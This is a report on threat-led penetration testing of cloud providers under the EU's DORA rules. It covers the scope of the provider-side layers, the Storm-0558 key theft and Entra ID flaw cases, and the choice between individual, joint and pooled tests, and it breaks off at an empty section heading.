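# Pooled and Third-Party Threat-Led Testing of Cloud Providers That Hold Critical Assets

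## Threat-led tests and why shared clouds complicate them

A threat-led penetration test (TLPT) is a covert, controlled attack on an organisation's live computer systems, based on intelligence about its likely attackers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*, 2022) requires such tests of selected financial firms, mainly large banks, insurers, payment firms, exchanges and clearing houses.

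Many of these firms now run important systems on a cloud provider's machines, which they share with thousands of other customers. A bank can consent to an attack on itself but not on behalf of the provider or its other customers, so a test that the bank arranges alone normally covers only what the bank controls. EU law has two ways to address this limit: a pooled test, in which several financial firms test a provider they share, and direct supervision of the providers the sector depends on most.

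### What a threat-led test is

In an ordinary penetration test, a company hires specialists to look for flaws in a particular application or network. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains the detailed rules for TLPTs, acknowledges that ordinary penetration tests are useful for finding technical and configuration weaknesses, often in a single system in isolation. They leave out most of a real attack, such as whether a clerk opens an attachment, whether the help desk resets a password for a plausible caller, and whether the security team notices.

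A TLPT covers all of these. The legal definition in Springlex's *Article 1 Definitions*, an online copy of the rules, describes a TLPT as a controlled attack that imitates the methods of real attackers who pose a genuine threat. The attack is guided by intelligence, tailored to the one firm, and targets the critical systems the firm uses every day.

A bank might run its payment system in the cloud of a hyperscaler, one of the few very large cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. A threat-led test of that bank starts from a critical or important function, meaning an activity whose failure would seriously harm the bank or the financial system. Here that function is making customers' payments. Researchers spend about four weeks finding out which criminal or state groups attack banks of this kind, how they work, and what an outsider could learn about this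 bank, from exposed systems to leaked passwords. The testers use these findings to build attack scenarios, then spend at least twelve weeks trying to carry them out and reach agreed targets called flags, such as the ability to release a payment. If the testers get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, so that they can spend the remaining time on the later stages of the attack.

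The tests run on live systems that customers are using. A laboratory copy would be safer, but it would lack the real staff and the settings that have accumulated over time. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the European Central Bank's handbook for these tests, lists crashes, damage to critical systems, and the loss or disclosure of data among the risks of testing live systems.

Five parties take part.

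- The control team is the small group at the tested firm that knows of the test and manages it, joined where necessary by staff of the firm's outside providers.
- The blue team consists of the people who defend the systems without knowing of the test, at the firm and at its providers alike.
- The threat intelligence provider, always an outside company, researches the likely attackers and the target.
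- The testers, or red team, carry out the attack, and the largest banks must hire them from outside.
- The TLPT authority, a financial supervisor or central bank, follows the test through its own test managers and attests at the end that it met the rules.

The blue team's ignorance of the test matters because defenders who expect an attack watch more closely than usual, as the European Commission points out. The result then reflects a level of alertness that the bank does not normally maintain.

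A threat-led test has no pass or fail result. The ECB presents the outcome as a picture of strengths and weaknesses from which the firm should learn, and after the attack the testers and defenders review it together step by step. The attestation covers only how the test was conducted and does not certify that the firm is secure. A bank can receive one even if the testers reached every flag, but may not if it tipped off its own defenders, because a test manager can invalidate a test whose secrecy, safety or quality has broken down.

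### From CBEST to DORA

The Bank of England launched CBEST, its scheme for intelligence-led tests of financial firms, in 2014. The Dutch central bank followed in 2016 with TIBER-NL (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), and in 2018 the ECB used the Dutch model to create TIBER-EU, a common European framework that national authorities could choose to adopt. DORA, which has applied since 17 January 2025, made threat-led penetration testing (TLPT) a legal duty for the firms that authorities select. Article 26, reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires a test at least every three years, though a supervisor may ask a firm to test more or less often. The ECB revised TIBER-EU in January 2025 to fit the new law, and the Commission wrote its detailed rules to mirror TIBER-EU. In EU finance, a "TIBER test" and a "TLPT" are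 therefore largely the same exercise, and a firm that completes a TIBER test satisfies DORA as long as it also meets the authority's formal requirements.

### What the bank's own test leaves out

A public cloud provider owns data centres full of servers and rents out their capacity. Software called a hypervisor divides each physical server into several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. A bank's payment software may share a server with a retailer's web shop, and neither customer can see the other as long as the hypervisor keeps their virtual machines separate.

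When the bank's engineers want a new database, they send a request to the control plane, the provider's systems that create, configure and manage customers' resources. The control plane checks who is asking and whether they have permission, finds a machine with room, and sets up the database. The same systems serve the provider's other customers, though large providers run separate copies in different regions.

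The bank and the cloud provider therefore share responsibility for security. The bank decides which of its staff can log in, which of its systems face the internet, and how its payment software works. Only the provider can change the buildings, the servers, the hypervisor, the control plane and the access its own employees have. The exact division depends on the service. A bank that rents plain virtual machines must keep their operating systems up to date itself. If it rents a ready-made database, the provider does that work, and the bank is less able to see how well it is done.

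Suppose the testers deceive one of the bank's administrators, steal the administrator's login, enter the bank's cloud account and give themselves access to the payment database. Every step happens on the customer's side, so the bank can authorise, watch and stop it.

A second attacker bypasses the bank by deceiving an engineer at the provider, or by stealing a key that the provider's systems use to certify users' identities, and then reaches the same database through the control plane. This requires no mistake by anyone at the bank. The bank's defenders may see what looks like routine maintenance, or nothing at all if the traces are in logs that only the provider can read. Real intruders have used routes like this one, and a test confined to the bank would not cover them.

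The bank can imitate the second half of that attack. Its control team gives the testers a powerful login as a leg-up, and they proceed as if they had already breached the provider. The bank learns whether it would notice the intruder and how well it would recover, but not how hard the provider is to break into or whether the provider's security staff would have caught the attacker earlier. Those two unknowns matter more to a bank deciding how far to trust its provider.

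The bank also cannot simply tell its testers to continue into the provider's systems. Under TIBER-EU, the tested firm is responsible for the test and its risks, and before the attack starts it should make sure that backups exist and that it can restore the systems in scope. A bank cannot do this for a control plane it does not own. If that control plane failed, the damage would reach hospitals, shops and rival banks that had not agreed to the test. Secrecy is also difficult, because someone at the provider has to know about the test to permit it and, if necessary, stop it, while the provider's defenders must not know. Defenders who mistake the attack for a real one may lock the bank's account or warn other customers.

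The rules allow the provider's staff to sit on the control team and count its defenders as part of the blue team. The ECB also wants the control team placed so that it hears of anything the provider detects. But each of these arrangements needs the provider's cooperation, which one customer among thousands is poorly placed to get.

### How often shared providers are the cause

DORA requires financial firms to report major incidents in their information and communications technology (ICT), meaning those that seriously harm the systems behind critical or important functions. The *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), published by the European Supervisory Authorities, the three EU agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets, gives the first annual count. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, and about 980 of them (29%) came from a failure at a third party.

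In that 29%, "third party" includes other financial firms and infrastructure operators as well as technology companies, and the agencies give no separate figure for cloud providers. Two of the events behind the year's peaks did not involve a hyperscaler. In February a faulty storage component stopped TARGET2, the central banks' own settlement system, for about ten hours, and in April a blackout cut power across Spain and Portugal. Every affected firm also files its own report, so a single breakdown at a shared supplier can appear dozens of times. The percentage therefore measures how widely other companies' failures affect firms, and is a poor guide to how often providers fail. The agencies expect to be able to identify failures at the most critical providers once they can link incident reports to DORA's register of technology contracts.

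A later figure from the ECB is lower. *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Sándor Gardó, Benjamin Klaus, Guido Pistorius and Jonas Wendelborn, 2026) examined cyber risk at euro area banks. About one in five cyber incidents at those banks began at a third-party provider, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). The supervisory agencies counted every kind of financial firm in the EU, not just euro area banks, which may account for some of the gap.

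Few of the incidents were malicious. The European Supervisory Authorities class 10% of the 2025 total, about 340, as cybersecurity-related. A third of the attacks were floods of traffic meant to make a service unavailable, which do not require breaking in, and 31% involved stealing or altering data. System failures or malfunctions contributed to half of all major incidents. According to EconoTimes, the ECB likewise found that malicious actions made up a "relatively small share" of major incidents and that no cyber incident has yet become systemic in the euro area's banks. The supervisory agencies do not report how many of the failures at third parties were attacks.

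These numbers are good evidence that financial firms depend on shared suppliers, but weak evidence that attackers often get in through those suppliers. A bank worried mainly about outages would do better to spend its money on backups and recovery drills than on a TLPT.

The argument for testing providers rests on how much damage a rare attack could do. A few large companies outside the EU handle much of the banks' outsourcing, and the ECB thinks an incident at one of them could affect large parts of the banking system. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) names "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" as an amplifier of operational risk. In a speech on banking supervision, the ECB (2025) had already warned that some functions banks outsource to cloud companies are difficult or impossible to replace, so problems at a supplier can spread to banks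 that were not attacked.

Low attack counts are also less reassuring than they look, because firms can only report the intrusions they notice. The supervisory agencies take the low counts as a sign that existing defences work, and they may well be right, but a covert test is one of the few ways to find out what firms miss. Past attacks may also be a poor guide to future ones because cheap AI agents are lowering the cost of attacks. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026) reports the ECB's finding that Chinese models matched Anthropic's Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests four months after its release in April 2026. Only the most advanced models could manage harder tests. Large cloud providers may get early access to those models and have the staff to use them in defence, so a bank could be safer in a hyperscaler's cloud than in its own data centre.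 Whether it is depends on the security of the provider's side, which the bank's own test cannot reach.

AI developers face the same difficulty. Many of them keep their most valuable asset, the weights of their models (the learned numbers that make up a model), on machines owned by cloud companies. A developer that tests only its own side leaves the cloud company's side untested, as the bank does.

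## Deciding which of the cloud provider's systems belong in the test

Article 26 of DORA, which Springlex reproduces, requires a bank to identify every system, process and technology behind its critical or important functions, including the ones it has outsourced. The bank then assesses which of these functions the test needs to cover. That assessment determines the test's scope, and the supervisor must validate it.

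A bank's duty to identify critical systems is wider than its duty to test them. Each test must cover several or all of the bank's critical functions, and the law's recitals leave the bank free to choose which ones. If payments depend on the provider's control plane, the bank must identify the control plane even if it never tests it. If the bank includes the provider in the test's scope, it must also make sure that the provider takes part.

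The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, published in November 2025 for the large banks that the ECB supervises directly, is more specific. Banks should consider including the provider's infrastructure, processes and people, depending on how far these support the bank's systems or could harm them. The harm criterion can bring in people and systems that don't handle payments. For example, a support engineer at the provider plays no part in moving money but may be able to get into the database that records it. The guide is not binding, and it recommends only that banks consider including these things, so a bank may leave the engineer out if it can justify the choice to its supervisor.

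### The layers of a cloud

Dividing the cloud into seven layers helps define the scope of the test. The bank controls the first layer completely and can test all of it alone. This layer consists of the bank's accounts with the provider, the settings of its databases and networks, and the payment software. An intruder who takes over an account here gets whatever that account can reach, which may be one unimportant server or the entire payment system.

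The bank and the provider share responsibility for the next layer, identity and access. The bank sets the login rules, and the provider runs the service that checks each login and issues a token, a digital pass that other services accept in place of a password. The provider signs each token with a secret key so that those services can recognise it as genuine. Someone who steals that key can make tokens for anyone it covers, possibly at thousands of organisations, whereas stealing one employee's token gives only that employee's access. The bank can test its own login rules and permissions, but not the system that issues the tokens.

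The control plane belongs to the provider. The bank can test what an intruder could do there with a stolen administrator login, such as copying the payment database, but it cannot test whether someone could take over the control plane itself and so gain control of many customers' resources.

Isolation between customers depends on more than the hypervisor. Some services run several customers' programs in containers, which are lighter partitions that share one operating system. Others keep many customers' records in a common system and check which customer is making each request. If the isolation fails, one customer can reach another's data even if the victim has made no mistake. A bank can probe the isolation from its own account within tight limits, but it needs the provider's involvement for a thorough test, which means trying to cross into another customer's area.

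Key management covers a different set of keys, those that encrypt stored data. Anyone who obtains them can read stolen copies of the data. The bank can leave these keys to the provider, manage them itself inside the provider's service, or keep them outside the cloud. It can test which of its own staff and programs can use the keys, but not how well the provider's key service resists attack. Keeping the keys outside the cloud reduces the risk but does not remove it, because the payment software normally has to decrypt data on the provider's machines to work on it.

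The provider's support staff and administrators repair the servers, answer customers' requests for help and run the systems described above. How much an attacker gains by deceiving one of them depends on how much access that person has and whether a second person has to approve its use. Customers see little of these arrangements and have no right to test them on their own.

The lowest layer consists of the servers, their chips and built-in software, and the companies that make and maintain them. Tampering here could give an attacker control beneath the hypervisor, where the bank's monitoring would not detect it. No customer can test this layer, and even with the provider's full cooperation, a few months of attacks on live systems would be a poor way to examine a supply chain.

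### What customers may attack without permission

Customers of the three largest cloud companies can run penetration tests on their own cloud resources without prior approval. Microsoft dropped its approval requirement for Azure on 15 June 2017. According to Google's *Cloud Security FAQ*, customers do not need to contact the company if their tests affect only their own projects. AWS requires no approval for penetration tests on resources in the customer's own account.

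AWS's permission for customer penetration tests covers only listed services, according to its *Vulnerability Reporting*. An archived copy of AWS's *Penetration Testing* from March 2022 listed eight, though the list may have changed since. AWS allows no customer penetration tests on Connect, its call-centre service.

A threat-led test also goes beyond what AWS means by a penetration test. AWS treats red-team exercises, simulated phishing and malware testing as "other simulated events", for which the customer must submit a form describing the plan, its risks and the desired outcomes. A bank on AWS therefore has to tell the provider about its test even if the testers never leave the bank's own account. The bank's control team would do well to first find out who reads the form, since some readers may belong to the blue team.

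The companies forbid customers from testing almost anything other than the customers' own systems. AWS customers may not assess infrastructure outside their own account or the AWS services, and must contact AWS immediately if they come across a flaw. Google bars customers from testing its services for limitations or vulnerabilities unless their contract expressly permits it. The version of the policy that Google (2025) last modified on 13 October 2025 contained the same ban. Google (2026) updated the policy on 9 February and has since replaced that version too.

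Microsoft publishes the most detailed rules. Testers may not

- access data belonging to Microsoft or to other customers, a ban that expressly covers the weights of AI models;
- use anyone else's passwords or other secrets, even ones that have leaked publicly;
- deceive Microsoft's employees, or use Microsoft's services to deceive others;
- try to make a service unavailable;
- go any further once they have shown that a flaw exists.

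Microsoft encourages some tests of isolation. Customers may create several test accounts and try to cross from one to another, and they may try to break out of certain shared containers if they stop as soon as they succeed. The company reserves the right to interrupt any attack, whether or not it is part of a valid test.

Both Microsoft and AWS let approved partners simulate floods of traffic, so a bank can test its resistance to them without a special agreement.

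Requiring testers to stop at the first proof of a flaw makes sense for a company with thousands of customers to protect, but it rules out most of what a threat-led test is for. Unless the provider explicitly agrees, testers cannot find out what an attacker could reach through the flaw or how long the provider's defenders would take to notice them. The current Microsoft and AWS rules are undated, so a control team should keep a copy of the text it relied on when it set the scope.

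### The stolen Microsoft signing key

The best-documented attack on the provider's side took place in May and June 2023, when a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558. The main account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, which brought together US officials and private experts to investigate major incidents, interviewed Microsoft, its competitors and several of the victims.

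The intruders had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for its consumer accounts. They could use it to make their own tokens, which Microsoft's systems accepted as genuine. The key should have opened only consumer mail, but a flaw in how Exchange Online checked tokens let it open company and government mailboxes too. The group could therefore access essentially any Exchange Online account in the world, but used this access against only 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

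Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced its consumer keys by hand, and stopped replacing them in 2021 after the process caused a large outage. It had no automatic warning that an old key was still valid.

The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June 2023. Its security staff had written a custom alert based on a log of access to mailboxes, which Microsoft at the time supplied only to customers who paid for a premium licence. Few if any of the other victims had that log. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft on 23 June, more than two weeks after the intruders first got in. Commerce could not reconstruct what had happened, because Microsoft had not kept the detailed log for customers without the licence. Microsoft first assumed that someone had stolen users' passwords or devices, and did not work out until 26 June that the tokens were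 forged.

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It noted that other large providers already had controls that Microsoft lacked. When the board finished its work in March 2024, Microsoft had examined 46 hypotheses and still did not know how or when the key was stolen. The board described the company as it was then, and Microsoft had already begun a programme of security changes, so the board's report is poor evidence about Microsoft's defences today.

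No customer's own test could have found the stolen key or the flaw that widened its reach. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had the same limitation when it tried to recreate the attack, because it could not forge a token without the key. It made ordinary tokens instead and imitated the way the intruders had downloaded mail. Later forensic work confirmed that the imitation was accurate except for the forgery. From this CISA learned that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the premium log.

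A bank that ran the same kind of exercise, with a leg-up for its testers, might well have learned that it lacked the log it needed, or that it had the log but nobody was reading it. Most of the victims would have benefited from knowing this before June 2023.

A test on Microsoft's side might have found more. The board thought an alarm for tokens that did not match how Microsoft makes them would probably have stopped or exposed the attack, and a covert test could have revealed that Microsoft had no such alarm. Testers might also have found a route from the office network to the keys. The same group had entered that network in 2021 through the computer of an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought, although Microsoft has no direct evidence that this was how the group got the key.

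A list of active keys and their ages would have exposed the 2016 key without any attack. A document review would probably have missed the flaw in Exchange Online, though, because on paper consumer keys worked only for consumer mail.

### A flaw in the isolation between customers

In July 2025 the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, the service that manages logins for organisations using Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's internal systems used undocumented tokens to act on behalf of users, and an older interface failed to check properly which customer such a token belonged to. From his own test account, Mollema could have logged in as any user of almost any other organisation, The Stack reported. Mollema wrote in *One Token to rule them all* that this included the most powerful administrators, who could create accounts and grant them any permission.

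The victim could have done little about it. The tokens bypassed customers' own access rules, left no log entries and remained valid for 24 hours with no way to cancel them, according to an alert from Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, ADGM (2025). Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July and Microsoft fixed it by 17 July, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025) gives the flaw the highest possible severity score and lists a proof of concept but no attacks. Because the tokens left no log entries, attacks could have gone undetected.

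This case complicates the division into layers, because Mollema found a flaw on the provider's side from a customer's position. A bank's testers could in principle have done the same, but it is unlikely, since they have targets to reach at one bank and little reason to search for unknown flaws in a service that thousands of researchers already study. If they had found it, Microsoft's rules would have required them to stop and report it. Paying independent researchers to report such flaws is probably a better way to find them than a TLPT. A TLPT on the provider's side could still show whether its defenders would notice someone exploiting one.

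When Microsoft published the flaw in September 2025, it told customers that they did not need to do anything, as SecurityWeek noted. Customers had nothing to repair, but a bank could still learn from the notice that its isolation had failed for a time. Banks do not always get such a notice, because cloud providers do not always disclose flaws that they can fix without the customer's help, as the Cyber Safety Review Board found.

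### Two breaches in 2026

More recent breaches are harder to attribute to either the provider or its customers. In August 2026 a hacker claimed to have stolen millions of records from the Azure accounts of McDonald's, Vodafone and other large companies (Arghire, 2026, *Fortune 500 Companies Hit in Azure Data Theft Campaign*). If the hacker got in through those companies' own logins or settings, a customer-side test is the right way to find such weaknesses, and a bank should still check its own configuration even though the headline names Azure.

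In November, hackers breached Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform, according to *Hackers breached the US Air Force's Cloud One platform, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Hackers reportedly infiltrated the Air Force's cloud systems* (Holt, 2026) reports that the breach was discovered during work on a system upgrade. It did not affect mission-critical or classified systems, according to *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (SecurityWeek, 2026). The investigation is still open, so it is too early to say which layer failed or whether any test would have found the weakness.

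Stanciuc reported that the breach halted migrations to the platform and blocked updates. An intrusion into a shared platform can leave its users unable to change their own systems, even if the intruder never reaches their data. A bank can rehearse that situation without the provider's help by checking whether it could keep making payments for a week with its cloud configuration frozen.

### Sorting the layers for the payment system

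The bank with its payment system in a hyperscaler's cloud can settle the scope in five steps.

1. The control team follows a payment from the customer's order to settlement and lists every system it passes through. It then adds the systems and people that could change, read or stop any of these, such as the control plane and the provider's support staff.
2. For each entry, the team notes whether the bank or the provider can change it. Where the answer is "both", as with identity, it splits the entry in two.
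3. The team compares the bank's part with the provider's current testing rules and files whatever forms they require.
4. For the provider's part, it decides what only a live attack could reveal, and puts those items in a request to the provider.
5. It looks for documentary evidence on everything else, and records what remains unexamined.

For this bank, the result might look as follows.

| Layer | The bank's own test | A test with the provider | On paper |
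|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and configuration | The full attack, from a deceived employee to the release of a payment | Not needed | Not needed |
| Identity and access | Login rules, stolen staff logins, excessive permissions | Theft of a signing key; detection of forged tokens | Age, reach and replacement of signing keys |
| Control plane | What a stolen administrator's login can do, and whether the bank notices | A path from the provider's office network to the bank's resources | Which actions the provider logs, and for how long |
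| Isolation between customers | Only the attempts that the provider's rules allow | Crossing between two customer accounts created for the test | Past flaws, including those the provider fixed itself |
| Key management | Which bank staff and programs can use or delete keys | Whether an intruder at the provider could use them | Where the keys are, and who can recover them |
| Support staff and administrators | How the bank checks a caller who claims to be from the provider | Deceiving a support engineer; misusing an administrator's access | Approval rules and records of staff access |
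| Hardware and suppliers | Recovery from backups or in another region | Rarely worthwhile on live systems | Audit reports, supplier checks, origin of equipment |

The requests for documents can be precise. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that providers replace signing keys automatically and often, for example monthly, and limit each key to a single customer where possible. It also recommended that they record every token they issue, so that they can reject any they did not issue, and keep logs of access to a key for at least two years after it expires. Each of the board's practices for protecting identity systems was already in use at one or more major providers, so a bank that asks about them is not asking for anything unusual. Google, for instance, told the board that it records tokens in a database wherever it can.

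If the provider will agree to only part of the request, the bank should probably prioritize the identity system, then the support staff. The stolen key and the Entra ID flaw both involved the identity system, and either could have exposed almost every customer at once. Two cases from one company are weak evidence about the whole industry, but any provider's identity system has a similar reach. The support staff come next because the law calls for testing people as well as machines, and documents can't show how an engineer would respond to a convincing caller.

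The control team lead records all this in a scope specification document. According to the European Central Bank, the bank's management body approves the scope, and the authority's test manager then approves the document after consulting the bank's supervisors. The document should name the layers that nobody will attack and give the reason for each. Otherwise, a director who reads "payment system tested" may assume that the test included the provider.

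## Choosing between an individual, a joint and a pooled test

A bank that wants testers to attack systems only its cloud provider can change must choose the test's legal form. In an individual test, one bank tests itself and the provider takes part. A joint test covers several financial firms in the same group that share systems. A pooled test covers several financial firms that share an outside provider, and the provider hires the testers.

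People in the industry often confuse joint and pooled tests. When the three European Supervisory Authorities consulted on the detailed rules, they found that many respondents used "pooled" for what is legally a joint test. The authorities expected joint tests to be more common than pooled ones. FIA, a trade association for derivatives markets, used "pooled" in its March 2024 response for tests "containing multiple financial institutions or third party providers", which would fit almost any test with more than one party. A pooled test has conditions that a joint test does not, so a group that mistakes its joint test for a pooled one may spend months negotiating a contract it doesn't need.

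### An individual test with the provider in scope

DORA starts with the individual test. Under Article 26(3), as reproduced by Springlex, the bank must secure the provider's participation and keeps full responsibility for complying with the regulation. If the provider delays the test, the bank has to answer to its supervisor, so the bank's contract with the provider is very important.

An individual test gives the fullest picture of one bank. The testers work only for that bank, so they can spend the whole attack phase on its configuration, and no competitor sees the results.

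How much an individual test shows about the provider depends on what the parties agree. The European Commission's rules require at least three attack scenarios, but in an individual test none of them has to target the provider's own systems. "Provider in scope" could mean a covert attack on the provider's support staff, or only that the provider's defenders belong to the blue team. A director or supervisor reading the scope document should check which meaning applies.

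FIA doubted that this form of test could work. It argued that the bank must assess the risks of the test, but its control team cannot properly assess systems that belong to someone else. If the supervisor then asks for a change of scope, the bank has to renegotiate with the provider, the testers and the threat intelligence company, any of whom may object and force another round of negotiation. FIA thought most of its objections applied equally to pooled tests, and it wanted authorities to postpone both until TIBER-EU offered comprehensive guidance.

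The guidance that followed gives little detail. The ECB's revised framework of January 2025 sets out general principles for tests with several parties, such as naming one control team to lead and settling early who receives which documents, so a bank that includes a hyperscaler in a test will have to work out much of that test's procedure itself.

### A joint test inside a group

Article 1(18) of the Commission's rules defines a joint test as one in which the firms either use the same in-group technology provider or belong to the same group and share ICT systems. DORA defines "in-group" fairly broadly, to include a technology company that belongs to a financial group and mainly serves firms in that group or in the same institutional protection scheme. These schemes are mutual-support arrangements of the kind that savings and cooperative banks run.

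The supervisors decide whether a test will be joint. When firms in several EU countries share systems in this way, their supervisors must assess together whether one test would be enough. They should prefer a joint test to separate tests if it saves the firms and supervisors money and staff, provided the test remains sound and effective.

For large banks, the European Central Bank considers the shared infrastructure, how similar the firms' critical functions are and how much they overlap, and whether the test is feasible. It normally decides before it sends the notification that starts a test, so a group that wants a joint test would benefit from raising the idea with its supervisors early.

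A joint test does not require showing that outside customers would suffer, and the in-group provider does not have to hire the testers. At least one scenario must include the provider's systems, in addition to the scenarios aimed directly at the member firms' critical functions. The provider's own testers count as the firms' internal testers. The largest banks must use external testers, so a group that includes one cannot rely on its provider's red team to carry out the test.

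Many groups keep their shared systems in a public cloud. The firms in such a group can still run a joint test because they share the systems, but the hyperscaler remains an outside provider whose participation they must secure. A joint test reduces the number of tests that the group brings to the hyperscaler, though it does not give the testers any extra right to go beyond the group's own accounts.

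### The conditions for a pooled test

Article 26(4) lets banks and a provider agree on a pooled test if the provider's participation in an individual test would be likely to harm customers outside DORA's scope, such as hospitals or shops. The harm can be to the quality or security of the services those customers receive, or to the confidentiality of data related to those services.

Expected harm to other banks does not count when choosing the type of test, at least if DORA covers those banks. The law addresses that harm separately by requiring the tested firms to control the risks to themselves, their counterparties and the financial sector.

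Somebody also has to explain why the test would probably hurt the provider's outside customers, since having such customers is not enough to justify pooling. This is easy if the testers will attack the system that signs login tokens for thousands of organisations, but much harder if they will stay inside the bank's own account and two dummy accounts that the provider has created for the test. If a control team designs its provider-side attack carefully enough, it may remove its own grounds for pooling, and an individual test would then be the right form.

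The article also does not mention repeated tests. A provider does not meet the condition just because it is tired of hosting tests for one bank after another, though it could argue that the repeated attacks would degrade its service to outsiders.

A pooled test requires a written agreement between the bank and the provider, which the article allows but does not oblige them to make. FIA had feared that an authority could force a pooled test on a bank. Under the final rules, the process starts with a bank that intends to run one. The authorities of the firms involved then assess whether the test is feasible and suitable, so the bank and a willing hyperscaler cannot decide on it alone.

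In a pooled test, the provider contracts directly with the tester, whereas in an individual test the bank does the hiring. The tester must be external, so the provider cannot use its own red team. Providers prefer pooling partly because the testers then have permission from the company that owns the systems, on confidentiality terms it has accepted. This arrangement also means that the provider selects and pays the testers who attack its systems.

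One financial firm directs the test, which is the main check on that conflict of interest. The firms' authorities agree on which firm to designate. The other members remain fully responsible for the impact of the test and do not hand that responsibility to the designated firm or the provider.

The size of the pool must fit the complexity and types of the services involved, but DORA gives no number. It requires the test to cover the relevant range of services that the members buy for their critical functions, so a pool whose members buy assorted services needs a wider test than a pool of banks that all rent the same hosted database. The ECB's framework advises keeping the number of parties low and including only firms that rely on common systems.

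If all this is in place, the pooled test counts as each member's own TLPT.

Recital 60, one of the explanatory notes at the start of DORA, confirms that the legislators meant pooled tests to be used narrowly, "only where" customers outside DORA are likely to suffer. They tied the designated firm and the limit on the number of participants to the aim of "a rigorous testing exercise". The recital does not include their reason, but they were probably worried that a test with many participants, whose attackers work for the company they are attacking, could easily become too gentle. They accepted that risk to protect bystanders who had not agreed to any test, not merely to save banks or providers money.

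The European Central Bank is stricter still. Under its November 2025 guide, it plans each large bank's test as an individual or joint test. It may allow a pooled test "in exceptional cases", if the bank proposes it and the provider and other necessary parties are willing. Authorities responsible for insurers, exchanges or smaller banks could decide differently. But the ECB attests large banks' tests, so a large bank should plan for an individual or joint test and treat a pooled one as a request that may fail.

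### Four cases

Suppose twenty banks from different groups use the same hyperscaler. They cannot run a joint test, because they are not in the same group and the hyperscaler belongs to none of their groups. A pooled test is possible if the planned attack would endanger the hyperscaler's other customers, as an attack on its identity system or control plane plausibly could.

But twenty banks are probably too many for one pool. One may rent plain virtual machines and another a complete hosted payment platform, so they would learn little from each other's scenarios. A better pool would be the six or seven banks that run the same function on the same services. The rest could test their own side individually and ask the cloud provider for documents about its side.

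A banking group with its own data centre company is the simplest of the four cases. The group's bank, insurer and payments firm all use an in-group provider, so the test is joint, even if people in the group call it pooled. The group does not need to consider customers outside DORA. If the data centre company rents capacity from a hyperscaler, however, it cannot consent to an attack on the hyperscaler's layer, and the group must secure an outside provider's participation.

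The word "pooled" best fits a test of a vendor that hosts trading software for ten unrelated banks. At least one maker of trading software, Murex, has attempted a pooled test. AFME's *DORA* (2024) describes an April 2024 workshop at which the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, a lobby group for banks, heard from the compliance manager for Murex's hosted service. The manager explained how Murex was conducting what AFME called a "Pooled TLPT" on the service.

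The exercise took place before DORA applied, so it shows that a vendor was willing to try the idea but gives little evidence of what supervisors would accept under Article 26(4). Ten banks that use the same software for the same function would make a practical pool, but a pooled test is lawful only if the vendor also has customers outside DORA and the test exposes them to risk. If the vendor gives every client a separate installation, an attack on one bank's copy may endanger nobody else, and the ten banks would then need individual tests. The case for pooling is much stronger if the same administrators and tools control all the installations, because an attack on them could reach every client.

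The fourth provider processes accounts only for financial firms. If DORA covers all of them, there is no outside customer to protect, so on a plain reading of the article a pooled test is unavailable. Oddly, each firm would then have to test the provider separately, even though the firms share it more completely than in any of the other cases.

The provider's lawyers should check the customer list closely before accepting this, because DORA does not cover every financial firm. A bank in Singapore with no EU licence is outside its scope, and so are small insurance brokers. A small payment firm that DORA covers but exempts from threat-led testing is still within scope, so it would not help the provider.

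If the condition fails, the firms have weaker options. They can schedule their individual tests so that the provider is not under attack all year. Or the provider could volunteer for its own test, since the European Central Bank (ECB) framework counts service providers among the entities that may undergo one. Such a test might reveal more about the provider than several rushed individual ones, but it would not fulfil the customers' own duty. The ECB does not accept even a large bank's voluntary test in place of the compulsory one.

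### How many tests one provider would face

The argument for pooling is strongest from the provider's side. Suppose 100 banks use the same hyperscaler, and each must test every three years and includes the hyperscaler every time. The provider would face about 33 tests a year. If the banks formed pools of ten, it would face about three a year.

These figures are illustrative and do not estimate any real provider's load. The table extends them on the assumption that the tests are spread evenly over the year and that, in every row but the last, the attack phase lasts the legal minimum of twelve weeks.

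| Arrangement | Tests a year | Attacks under way at any time, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 banks, all including the provider | 33 | 7.7 |
| 100 banks, one in five including the provider | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| Ten pools of ten, twelve weeks each | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Ten pools of ten, thirty weeks each | 3.3 | 1.9 |

Relying on individual tests alone has a serious drawback. If seven or eight covert attacks were under way at once, the few provider staff who knew about the tests would struggle to tell which test had set off each alarm, and whether a real intruder had set off one of them.

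Banks do not have to include the provider, and if one in five do, as in the second row, the load looks bearable without pooling. This weakens the case for pooling considerably. The Commission's rules also require the attack phase to be proportionate to the number of firms and providers involved, so a pool of ten is unlikely to finish in twelve weeks. At thirty weeks each, as in the last row, the ten pools would keep the provider under attack slightly more of the time than the twenty separate tests in the second row.

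Participants in AFME's workshop raised another way to reduce duplication. Supervisors could compare the results of individual tests and compile the weaknesses that several banks share. This would require no pool or special contract, but the participants were unsure whether supervisors have the staff for it.

### What a bank loses in a pool

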